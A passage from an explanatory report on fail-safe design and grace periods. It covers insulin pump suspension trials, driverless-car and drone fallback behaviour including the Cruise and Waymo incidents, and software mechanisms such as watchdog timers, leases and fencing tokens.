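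The main measure, which combined the depth and duration of each night-time low, was 37.5% smaller with suspension. Average glucose hardly differed. The trial tracked it with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects roughly the previous three months. The groups' changes differed by 0.05 percentage points, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.15, well below the trial's preset limit of 0.4.

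The result for severe lows is weak evidence, because all four would still fall in the larger group about 7% of the time if suspension made no difference.

The trial also recorded glucose after 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours. When insulin resumed, glucose was still below 70 mg/dL in 33% of cases. Two hours later it was below 70 in 4% and above 200 in 26%. These figures support the two-hour limit fairly well, because a shorter stop would have restarted insulin while more people had low glucose, and a longer one would probably have left more of them with high glucose by morning. But nobody recorded whether people had eaten during those four hours, so some of the rise may have come from food.

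The same data show how long people take to respond. Half of the night-time suspensions ended within 12 minutes, but 20% ran for two hours. Some of those users may have accepted the suspension and gone back to sleep. *Usage and effectiveness of the low glucose suspend feature* (Agrawal, Welsh and colleagues, 2011) found a similar pattern in everyday use. Across 27,216 suspensions by day and night, the median was just under 10 minutes and 11% lasted more than 115 minutes. Overnight, the response time often exceeds the grace period, so what the pump does after two hours matters a great deal.

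Restarting insulin promptly also matters after help arrives. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes societies, advises against relying on pump suspension to treat low glucose because it acts too slowly. The remedy is fast-acting sugar, but if a woman eats some while her pump stays off, her glucose may rise too far. The statement therefore recommends restarting basal insulin as soon as her glucose is normal.

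### The trial in people who could not feel a low

Newswise's *Sensor augmented insulin pump therapy reduces rate of severe hypoglycemic events* describes a six-month trial by Trang Ly, of a children's hospital in Perth, and colleagues. The trial enrolled 95 patients in Australia, with an average age of 19, who were less able to notice when their glucose was falling. They were randomised to an ordinary pump or one with a sensor and automatic suspension. The trial counted episodes of low glucose that caused a seizure or coma, or that the patient needed help to treat.

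After adjustment, the rate was 9.5 such events per 100 patient-months with suspension and 34.2 without. Average glucose didn't change in either group, and nobody had ketoacidosis or high glucose with ketosis.

The result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the suspension group had about six times as many events as the other group before the trial. Its count fell from 175 to 35, while the other group's fell from 28 to 16, so the suspension group still had more events. A group with an unusually bad record tends to improve anyway. The ordinary pumps also had no sensor, so some of the benefit may have come from the sensor's alarms rather than from stopping the insulin. ASPIRE gave sensors to both groups, so it is the better test of suspension itself.

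### Ketones, rare harm and faulty sensors

Bergenstal and colleagues reported no significant worsening of ketosis in ASPIRE, but the FDA noted more positive ketone tests in the suspension group. It concluded that the feature "may potentially worsen glycemic control", perhaps more so in people whose diabetes was less well controlled than the participants'.

Participants tested their blood for ketones when their glucose exceeded 300 mg/dL or they had symptoms. The suspension group recorded 340 tests for high glucose, of which about 30 exceeded 0.6 millimoles per litre, and the control group recorded 242, of which about 17 did. None of these cases progressed to ketoacidosis. The suspension group also had three episodes of severe high glucose with ketones after problems with the tube or needle that delivers insulin, while the control group had none. These numbers are too small to be conclusive,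 but the FDA's caution seems right.

The absence of ketoacidosis over three months is also limited evidence of safety. When an event doesn't happen in n independent chances, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. The suspension group contributed about 30 patient-years, so the result is consistent with a rate as high as 10 cases per 100 patient-years. There were 1,873 full-length suspensions, day and night combined, so the risk per suspension could be as high as one in 620.

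Pooling the trials makes rare harms only a little easier to detect. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2023 systematic review, found 11 studies of suspending pumps with 1,130 participants in total. The longest lasted 12 months. A harm that affects one user in several thousand each year could easily be missing from all of them.

Faulty sensors are even harder to study, because ASPIRE used the same sensors to trigger the suspensions and to measure the results, with no independent check. On average, the sensor's readings differed from a reference measurement by 13.6%, or nearly 10 mg/dL at a reading of 70. The main analysis also excluded lows that followed an implausibly fast change in the readings. This was sensible for measuring real lows, but it removed some of the cases most likely to involve a sensor fault.

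During one of the four severe lows in the control group, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL. Nearly all the suspensions in the trial happened at a threshold of 70, so a pump with that setting would probably have kept delivering insulin throughout the emergency.

The two-hour limit on suspension can also fail. Bergenstal and colleagues reported "prolonged pump suspensions" in one participant, which they attributed to the device. The suspensions caused no harm, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen among hundreds of thousands of users.

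### Predicting the low

Later pumps suspend insulin before glucose reaches the user's low limit. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G does this when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the limit and the pump predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL in half an hour, according to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* (2023). With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump could suspend insulin at a reading of 125 if it predicted a fall to 80 in half an hour.

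Stopping the pump earlier deals with the delay in insulin absorption better than stopping it for longer. Elleri and colleagues report that in the laboratory tests with a 90-minute stop, predicting lows 30 minutes ahead prevented 56% of them, and predicting 45 minutes ahead prevented 80%. Some predicted lows would not have happened even without a stop, so the stop still needs a time limit.

The two-hour maximum still applies. In January 2026 the FDA cleared Medtronic's current predictive software, which suspends insulin for at least 30 minutes and at most two hours, according to Innolitics, a firm that republishes such clearances. The pump resumes delivery when the time is up or when the conditions that caused the suspension have passed.

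### Automated delivery and lost sensor data

Most new systems go further and adjust the basal flow continuously. Tandem's Control-IQ+ predicts glucose half an hour ahead and changes the flow every five minutes. It can also give one automatic correction dose an hour. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it returns to the user's programmed basal rates, according to a training presentation from Advocate Health (2026), a US hospital group.

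In this fallback, the pump keeps delivering basal insulin at its programmed rates for as long as the insulin and battery last. This protects well against ketoacidosis but not against low blood glucose, because the pump needs sensor readings to determine when to suspend. If the signal fails while a sleeper's glucose is falling, the pump will still deliver the ordinary basal dose. The programmed rates may also be months out of date, since automatic adjustment can hide a bad setting.

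When Medtronic's MiniMed 780G lacks the readings for automatic control, it instead delivers a fixed "safe basal" rate for up to four hours and then returns to the user's own settings. It also prompts the user to take a finger-prick reading if it has been at its lowest or highest permitted rate for several hours. Either can mean that the sensor is wrong, and a long spell at the highest rate can also mean that the insulin isn't reaching the body. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the system, a newer sensor for this pump lasts six days and then works for another 24 hours, so the user has time to replace it before the readings stop.

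These fallbacks work only while the pump can still deliver insulin. In August 2025 Tandem warned owners of some t:slim X2 pumps that a speaker fault could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. By then the company had received reports of 59 injuries. This stop had no two-hour limit, and insulin stayed off until the user noticed. Stopping may have seemed cautious because a pump that can't sound an alarm has lost its best way to alert the user.

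## Driverless cars and drones that stop or turn back, 2016 to 2026

Like an insulin pump, a driverless car stops when it can't continue, but the people most at risk from a long stop are often outside the car, such as drivers coming up behind it and patients whose ambulances can't get past.

### What the minimal risk condition requires

The safe state of an automated vehicle is called the *minimal risk condition*. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". J3016 grades automation by level. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the software signals. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the software must reach the minimal risk condition by itself, though it may drive only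 in certain areas or weather.

The definition sets no duration and hardly restricts where the car may stop. The car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane first or drive itself back to a depot. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) called the term ambiguous. The word "minimal" also understates the risk when a car has stopped in the fast lane. UN drafters have since used a weaker term, "mitigation risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises their guidance, under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing.

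In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation asked developers, in voluntary guidance, to document how their vehicles would fall back to a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classified the manoeuvres that bring a vehicle to that condition. The two simplest types are a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

### Ten seconds for the driver

United Nations Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, contains the most precise fallback sequence. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads while the driver does something else. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

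When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning to the driver to take over. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds, and the system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits until at least ten seconds after the demand began, then starts to slow down in its lane and switches on its hazard lights. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Once stationary, it leaves the hazard lights on and doesn't move again until the driver acts.

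| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 14 s | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 19 s | 524 m |

At the higher speed, the software therefore has to drive safely for about half a kilometre after asking for help. For an event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough for the whole sequence to finish before the event. The basic condition on grace periods applies here too, on a scale of seconds. Ten seconds can be enough because the driver is already in the car and only has to look up.

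### When nobody is in the driving seat

A driverless taxi has to get help from outside the car. In J3016's example, a Level 4 car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons assistance. Many stops involve no fault. If the software can't determine what to do, the car waits where it is and requests advice from *remote assistance* staff, who look through its cameras. Under J3016, these staff don't steer or brake. They might confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag that the car can drive over.

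If advice doesn't get the car moving, the company sends a crew to drive it away or a truck to tow it. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what firefighters do when they find a car in their way. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls to a firefighter, who drives it out of the way.

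These steps are a form of staged support, but a company can't easily promise when each will begin. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported that stops by cars from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had lasted from minutes to hours. Cruise did not disclose the durations.

### The seconds before the stop

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electronics, limits how long the car can take to become safe. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if nothing responds to the fault. If the car can't become safe at once, it drives in a reduced mode, called *emergency operation*, until it can. The *emergency operation tolerance time interval* is how long this can continue without unreasonable risk.

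Suppose a driverless car's main steering computer fails in a bend at 90 km/h, and without steering the car would leave its lane in half a second. That half second is the fault-tolerant time interval. If a monitor detects the fault in 0.1 seconds and a backup computer takes over 0.15 seconds later, the response uses half the interval.

The car is now steering with no further backup. If the second computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and the designers accept a one in 500,000 chance that it fails before the car has stopped, then emergency operation may last

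10,000 hours ÷ 500,000 = 0.02 hours = 72 seconds

A car that needs 40 seconds to cross to the shoulder and stop has 32 seconds to spare. In a tunnel where the nearest refuge is two minutes away, it has to stop in its lane.

Both intervals are grace periods, but other parts of the car respond during them because no person could. They end when the car reaches its safe state. ISO 26262 does not specify how long the car can then stay in that state.

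### Why a stopped car isn't passive

A parking brake holds a car still by friction, which is about as passive as a machine gets in the IAEA's sense. But it only prevents the car from rolling. Whether anyone gets hurt depends largely on drivers of other vehicles noticing the car and steering around it.

A rough formula shows how much the place matters. If n vehicles approach in the lane each hour and each has a chance p of failing to avoid the car, the chance of a collision within t hours is

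P = 1 − exp(−npt)

If p is one in 20,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, P reaches 1% after 8 minutes on a busy urban motorway with 1,500 vehicles an hour in the lane. On a side street with 30 vehicles an hour, it takes nearly seven hours, so the same car with the same brake has a grace period 50 times as long. A crash on the side street would probably also happen at a lower speed.

A stopped car is at risk from the first second, because the next vehicle could hit it, whereas the water in a reactor's roof tank fully protects the fuel until it runs low. The car's "grace period" is only the time until its accumulating risk passes a limit that somebody has chosen. The formula also leaves out everyone stuck behind the car.

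Pulling over before stopping can be more dangerous than stopping in the lane. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, seriously injuring her.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which struck her and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise said its car could not avoid her, in a statement published with a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's actions, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

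The woman fell out of view of the laser sensor's object detection, and the car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. The software then classified the crash as a side impact, although the car had hit her head-on. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over to the kerb and clear the road, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

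The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not recognise this because its estimate of the car's position was wrong. The manoeuvre could therefore have achieved very little, even if the crash had been a minor scrape.

Nobody could have stopped the car remotely. At 7.7 miles per hour, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. Even allowing for acceleration and braking, a staff member would have had only a few seconds to notice the crash, understand it and intervene.

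The designers had to choose whether a car should stay put or move after a crash, a choice like the one on Fukushima's isolation condensers. Staying put risks another collision and a blocked street, while moving risks harm to anyone under or beside the car. The better choice depends on what the car has hit, which is what its sensors are least able to detect after a crash. Moving makes sense only when the software has good evidence that nothing is underneath. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind.

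Cruise's dealings with regulators made things worse. It initially told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played, or tried to play, video of the dragging in meetings, but staff "did not verbally point out these facts" even when a poor connection kept officials from seeing them, as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within a month of the collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end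 of 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo (2026) reported this figure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two regulators of driverless cars.

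Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

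| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals go dark, and the cars cross without much trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
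| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports of stationary cars |

Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the length of the outage and the cars' cautious driving at fully dark traffic signals together caused the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set a few minutes before 5 p.m. that day, so nightfall may have lowered the software's confidence in hundreds of cars at once. Waymo has not cited nightfall as a cause.

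The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two for each car in the area. Several accounts mistakenly describe these as over 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of all stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve 62 cars according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), or at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority.

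How long the cars were stopped is still largely unknown. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to give regulators even the number of stops. Waymo also declined to tell a city hearing in March how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the SFCTA's summary (2026). The city's records are partial, but they show that one stationary car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

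Waymo's human support also failed. While handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline had already shown this weakness. SFMTA reports that during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes to get through the hotline's delays and still got no effective response.

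Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, since each car did what its designers intended and the trouble came from hundreds of them doing it at once. But letting a car wait indefinitely for an answer was also a design choice.

### Why remote help runs out all at once

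A company can serve a large fleet with few remote staff because cars normally need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car drives for an hour on average between requests, and each request takes an operator one minute. On average, about 13 cars need an operator at any moment. With 20 operators, a request has about a 6% chance of having to wait, and the average wait is roughly half a second, according to the standard formula for call centres (Erlang C).

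Now suppose that the signals go dark and every car needs confirmation after six minutes of driving. Let N be the number of cars, s the operator's time per request, c the number of operators and D the driving time between requests. The operators can answer c/s requests a minute, so if they are all busy, each car's turn comes round once every Ns/c minutes. The car drives for D of those minutes and stands for the rest:

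W = Ns/c − D = (800 × 1)/20 − 6 = 34 minutes

| Invented fleet of 800 cars | Driving time between requests | Operators | Standing time per request | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 min | 20 | 1 min | 13 |
| Power cut | 6 min | 20 | 34 min | 680 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 6 min | 40 | 14 min | 560 |
| Power cut, far fewer requests | 45 min | 20 | 1.2 min | 20 |

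Demand on operators, allowing for the time each request takes, rose about ninefold, and the time vehicles spent standing rose 34-fold. Doubling the staff would barely help. Keeping up would take about 115 operators, and nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Cutting the number of requests by seven-eighths would let the existing staff keep up.

The jam also builds quickly. In this example the number of standing cars grows roughly as 680(1 − e^(−t/6)), with t in minutes, so half of the eventual 680 have stopped after about four minutes. No company can call in enough people in that time, so whatever prevents the jam has to be in the cars or the control room before the lights go out.

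The model's invented staffing level is close to the real one. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. The real jam was much milder than the modeled one, presumably because most cars crossed most intersections with dark traffic signals without requesting remote help.

In the model, a car can leave as soon as it gets its answer, which is too optimistic. Photographs of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking one another. Stanford CIS pointed out that staff may then have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

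Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests for human checks. Jain explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that the company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there don't have to request a check at dark signals. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. By the arithmetic above, marking the area helps far more than the alert, if somebody does it within minutes. However, cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings is encouraging, although humans checked some of those crossings.

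### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. They belonged to Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, which had more than 1,000 cars in the city. Police blamed a "system failure".

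According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping on the spot. Some stopped on ring roads and caused rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries, and Baidu has not confirmed that a lost connection was the cause. If the account is right, the weakness was worse than San Francisco's, because a single fault stopped every car at once and may also have cut off the remote staff.

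A stopped car is safe for its passenger only if there is somewhere safe to get out. The robotaxis' doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into fast traffic. HotNews.ro's *Zeci de robotaxiuri s-au oprit în mijlocul drumului într-un oraș din China* (2026) cites local media reports that some were stuck in their cars for almost two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent and walked away.

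Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, and by early September the company had not published the cause or its fixes.

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in another San Francisco traffic jam on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A stationary driverless car still has to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kilowatts, a car with 15 kilowatt-hours left lasts five hours. After that, remote staff can't get it moving even when the road clears, and it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

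One disabled robotaxi held up a line of others, which waited behind it instead of driving around, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", which certainly started the problem, but the line of waiting cars suggests that the fleet also made the congestion worse.

### What the rules now cover

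Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required operators to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. This addresses delays like the 53-minute call, but not the time a crew takes to arrive. In the ambulance case, city staff first called Waymo 14 minutes after the ambulance set out, and 27 minutes later they were calling again to ask when a crew would arrive.

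SFMTA asked the state for broader measures. It wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and disclose the number, location and length of stops. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, made a similar request after the July jam, asking the state to set standards for extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Publishing the length of stops would probably help most, because people outside the company can't otherwise compare its response time with any limit.

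US federal vehicle standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights, while states have regulated how vehicles are operated. Federal regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but those reports can miss the main harm of a mass stoppage, because an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car isn't a crash.

The UN guidance on end states lets the manufacturer decide how a vehicle reaches one, since the process will vary with the situation. China's draft mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, is more demanding on one point. According to 凤凰网科技's article, it requires the car itself to respond sensibly to an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, without leaving the problem to remote staff. A rule like this would make the number of operators much less important in a disaster. It doesn't define a sensible response, though, and someone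 presumably thought it was sensible for a car to stop on an elevated ring road.

### Drones that lose their radio link

A car can stand still using little energy. But a drone with rotors uses nearly as much power to hover as to fly forward, so each minute it waits shortens the distance it can still cover.

When a drone loses the pilot's signal, it follows a *lost-link procedure*. It can wait where it is in case the signal returns, fly back to its starting point, or land at once. Many drones hover for a few seconds, then fly back, and land early if the battery gets too low.

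The energy needed for the return limits the hover. Let E be the energy left in the battery and E₀ the part kept for landing and reserve. If the drone uses power P_h to hover and P_r to fly, and has to cover a distance d at airspeed v against a headwind w, it can hover for at most

h = [E − E₀ − P_r × d/(v − w)] / P_h

Suppose a small drone is 3 kilometres out with 50 watt-hours left and must keep 15 of them in reserve. It uses 150 watts to hover and 170 watts to fly at 12 metres per second.

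| Headwind on the way back | Time to return | Energy to return | Longest possible hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 min | 12 Wh | 9 min |
| 6 m/s | 8 min | 24 Wh | 4½ min |
| 9 m/s | 17 min | 47 Wh | None; it can't get back |

A fixed timer of five minutes would be safe in still air but cut slightly into the reserve in the moderate wind. In the strong wind, the drone should already have turned back or should land where it is. The limit shrinks throughout the outward flight, so the flight computer has to keep recalculating it. A command-loss timer on a spacecraft can stay the same for months because sunlight replaces the energy the spacecraft uses.

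Radio signals often drop out briefly, so a drone with a very short timer would turn back at every gap and never finish a job. With a longer timer, a drone that continues on its route while the timer runs flies another 120 metres away for every extra ten seconds.

Airspace also limits what a drone can do after it loses its link. A hovering drone may block a helicopter, and a returning one has to fly above trees and buildings but below the legal ceiling, often 120 metres. Near airports, controllers need to know the return route beforehand so they can keep other aircraft away from it. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to alert them to the lost link. Landing at once uses the least energy and clears the air soonest, but it is dangerous if the drone is above a motorway or a crowd.

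On 4 July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of the Alauda Airspeeder, a 95-kilogram scale model of a planned flying racer, during a demonstration flight at Goodwood in southern England. British accident investigators found that the pilot operated a kill switch meant to cut the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. It came down only when its battery ran out, in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. The investigators concluded that the drone's makers had not built or tested it to any recognisable standard.

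A radio kill switch works only if its signal reaches the aircraft, so it is least dependable when the pilot has already lost control. An onboard device that cut the motors after a brief loss of signal would probably have dropped the Airspeeder inside the display area. In every other machine described so far, more stored energy meant a longer grace period, but a bigger battery on the Airspeeder would have prolonged the danger by keeping it among the airliners for longer.

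## Halting software before AI agents, 1989 to 2024

The Airspeeder's pilot, who was on the ground, could stop it only if a signal reached it. Software engineers often do the opposite and let a program run only while signals keep arriving. If contact fails, the program stops without a command. However, a program may fail to detect that its time has run out, and stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done.

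### Watchdog timers and heartbeats

A *watchdog timer* is a circuit that counts down to zero unless a program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs, the count runs out and the circuit restarts the processor or switches off the machine's outputs. Engineers choose the timer's length between two limits, much as they do for a spacecraft's command-loss timer. Suppose the program in a motor controller resets the timer at least every 20 milliseconds, a runaway motor does damage after 200 milliseconds, and shutting it down takes 50. Any setting between 20 and 150 milliseconds then works.

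The circuit keeps counting even when the program has frozen. But a program that produces wrong outputs on schedule will usually still reset the timer in time.

*Heartbeats* do a similar job between computers. One computer sends another a short message at regular intervals, and the receiver acts if several in a row fail to arrive. If a program sends heartbeats to its supervisor, missing messages alert the supervisor but don't stop the program. If the supervisor sends them and the program has to stop when they stop arriving, a broken link also stops the program.

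A missing heartbeat may mean the sender has crashed, or only that the network is slow. Kleppmann (2016), a distributed-systems researcher, calls this kind of timeout "just a guess that something is wrong". Suppose heartbeats come once a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A program that stops after three misses in a row will stop needlessly about every 12 days. If it waits for a fourth miss, it will stop needlessly about every three years, and it will run unsupervised for only one second longer. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so needless stops will be more common than this.

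### How long a lease should last

A *lease* gives a program permission to do something until a set time, and the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton, two computer scientists at Stanford University, introduced the idea for shared files in *Leases* (1989). A workstation often keeps a copy of a file from a central server. With a 10-second lease, it can use the copy for 10 seconds without checking whether the file has changed. Anyone who wants to change the file has to wait until every leaseholder approves the change or the leases run out. If a workstation crashes while holding a lease, the wait is at most 10 seconds.

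The server can also end a lease by not renewing it. Gray and Cheriton proposed that, for widely shared files such as standard commands, the server regularly broadcast a lease extension to all workstations. To change one of these files, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old lease to expire. An unreachable workstation can't block the change, because the server doesn't need to contact it.

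A short lease needs frequent renewal, while a long one prolongs the wait after a failure. The time for which the holder can use the lease is also slightly shorter than the term the server grants:

t_c = max(0, t_s − d − ε)

Here t_s is the term at the server, d is the time the grant takes to arrive and be processed, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. If the workstation reads files R times a second, and nobody else is using them, its renewal traffic as a share of the traffic from checking every time is

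1 / (1 + R × t_c)

Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864 reads a second while a workstation recompiled a program. The table's values for d (0.01 seconds) and ε (0.1 seconds) are assumptions.

| Lease term | Renewal traffic, compared with checking every time | Longest wait after the holder crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 57% | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 30 seconds |
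| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 10 minutes |

Most of the reduction in traffic comes from the first few seconds of a lease. When the workstation checked its files every time it used them, those checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. Gray and Cheriton estimated that a 10-second lease would leave total traffic only 4.5% higher than a lease that never expired, so they recommended about 10 seconds. On a slower network, where a message and its reply took a tenth of a second, they thought terms of 10 to 30 seconds would still be adequate.

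A very short lease can be worse than none. With the assumptions above, a lease of a tenth of a second expires before the workstation can use it, but the server still has to make other users wait for it.

For software that may act only while it holds a lease, the last column also gives the longest it should keep acting after its supervisor loses contact. A longer grace period is nearly always better for a reactor, but a longer lease lets a faulty program run longer. The lease determines only when the program stops, not how long the stopped state stays safe.

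If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. A holder whose clock loses one second in 10,000 overruns a 10-second lease by a thousandth of a second, which the allowance easily covers, but overruns a one-day lease by almost nine seconds. Longer leases therefore need a larger allowance.

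### A write that arrives after the lease has expired

Accurate clocks don't help a program that isn't running when its lease expires. Kleppmann described this problem while criticising Redlock, a method for issuing leases with the database Redis. Suppose a program obtains a lease on a file, but its computer pauses the program before it can change the file, perhaps to tidy up memory. Such pauses are usually brief but have sometimes lasted several minutes. The lease expires during the pause, and a second program obtains a new one and changes the file. The first program then resumes where it left off and overwrites the file with its outdated version. HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault.

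A program that checks its lease just before writing can still write after the lease expires, because it may pause between the check and the write. Even a program that never pauses can write too late if the network delays its message. In one incident at the software host GitHub, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time the lease service grants a lease. In his example, the first program receives token 33 and the second receives 34. Each program has to attach its token to everything it sends to the storage server. Once the server has accepted a write with token 34, it refuses the first program's late write with token 33. The first program doesn't have to detect that its lease has expired, because the storage server enforces the order.

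Hazelcast, a maker of data-storage software, describes the same sequence for a lock that a program loses when a pause makes it miss heartbeats. Developers of etcd, another system that issues leases, wrote two small programs that let anyone reproduce the late write and then block it with tokens, according to a copy of their notes hosted by Chromium.

Redlock's designer, who writes as antirez (2016), published a rebuttal the next day. Kleppmann agreed that some of its points were good but stood by his conclusions. They mainly disputed whether Redlock is safe enough, but the danger from a paused program applies to a lease from any service.

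Fencing tokens were meant to keep two programs from interfering with each other, so they need a small change before they can halt a single program. If no other program has taken over from the paused one, the storage server has never received token 34 and will accept the late write with token 33. To stop the program, an operator has to tell the server to refuse every token below 34, or the server has to check the expiry time itself.

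Either way, something outside the program has to enforce the expiry, and this protects only the resources that check it. A storage server can refuse an old token, but an ordinary email server will still deliver a late message.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital was running on schedule and its owners had full contact with it, so neither a watchdog nor a lease would have helped. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges.

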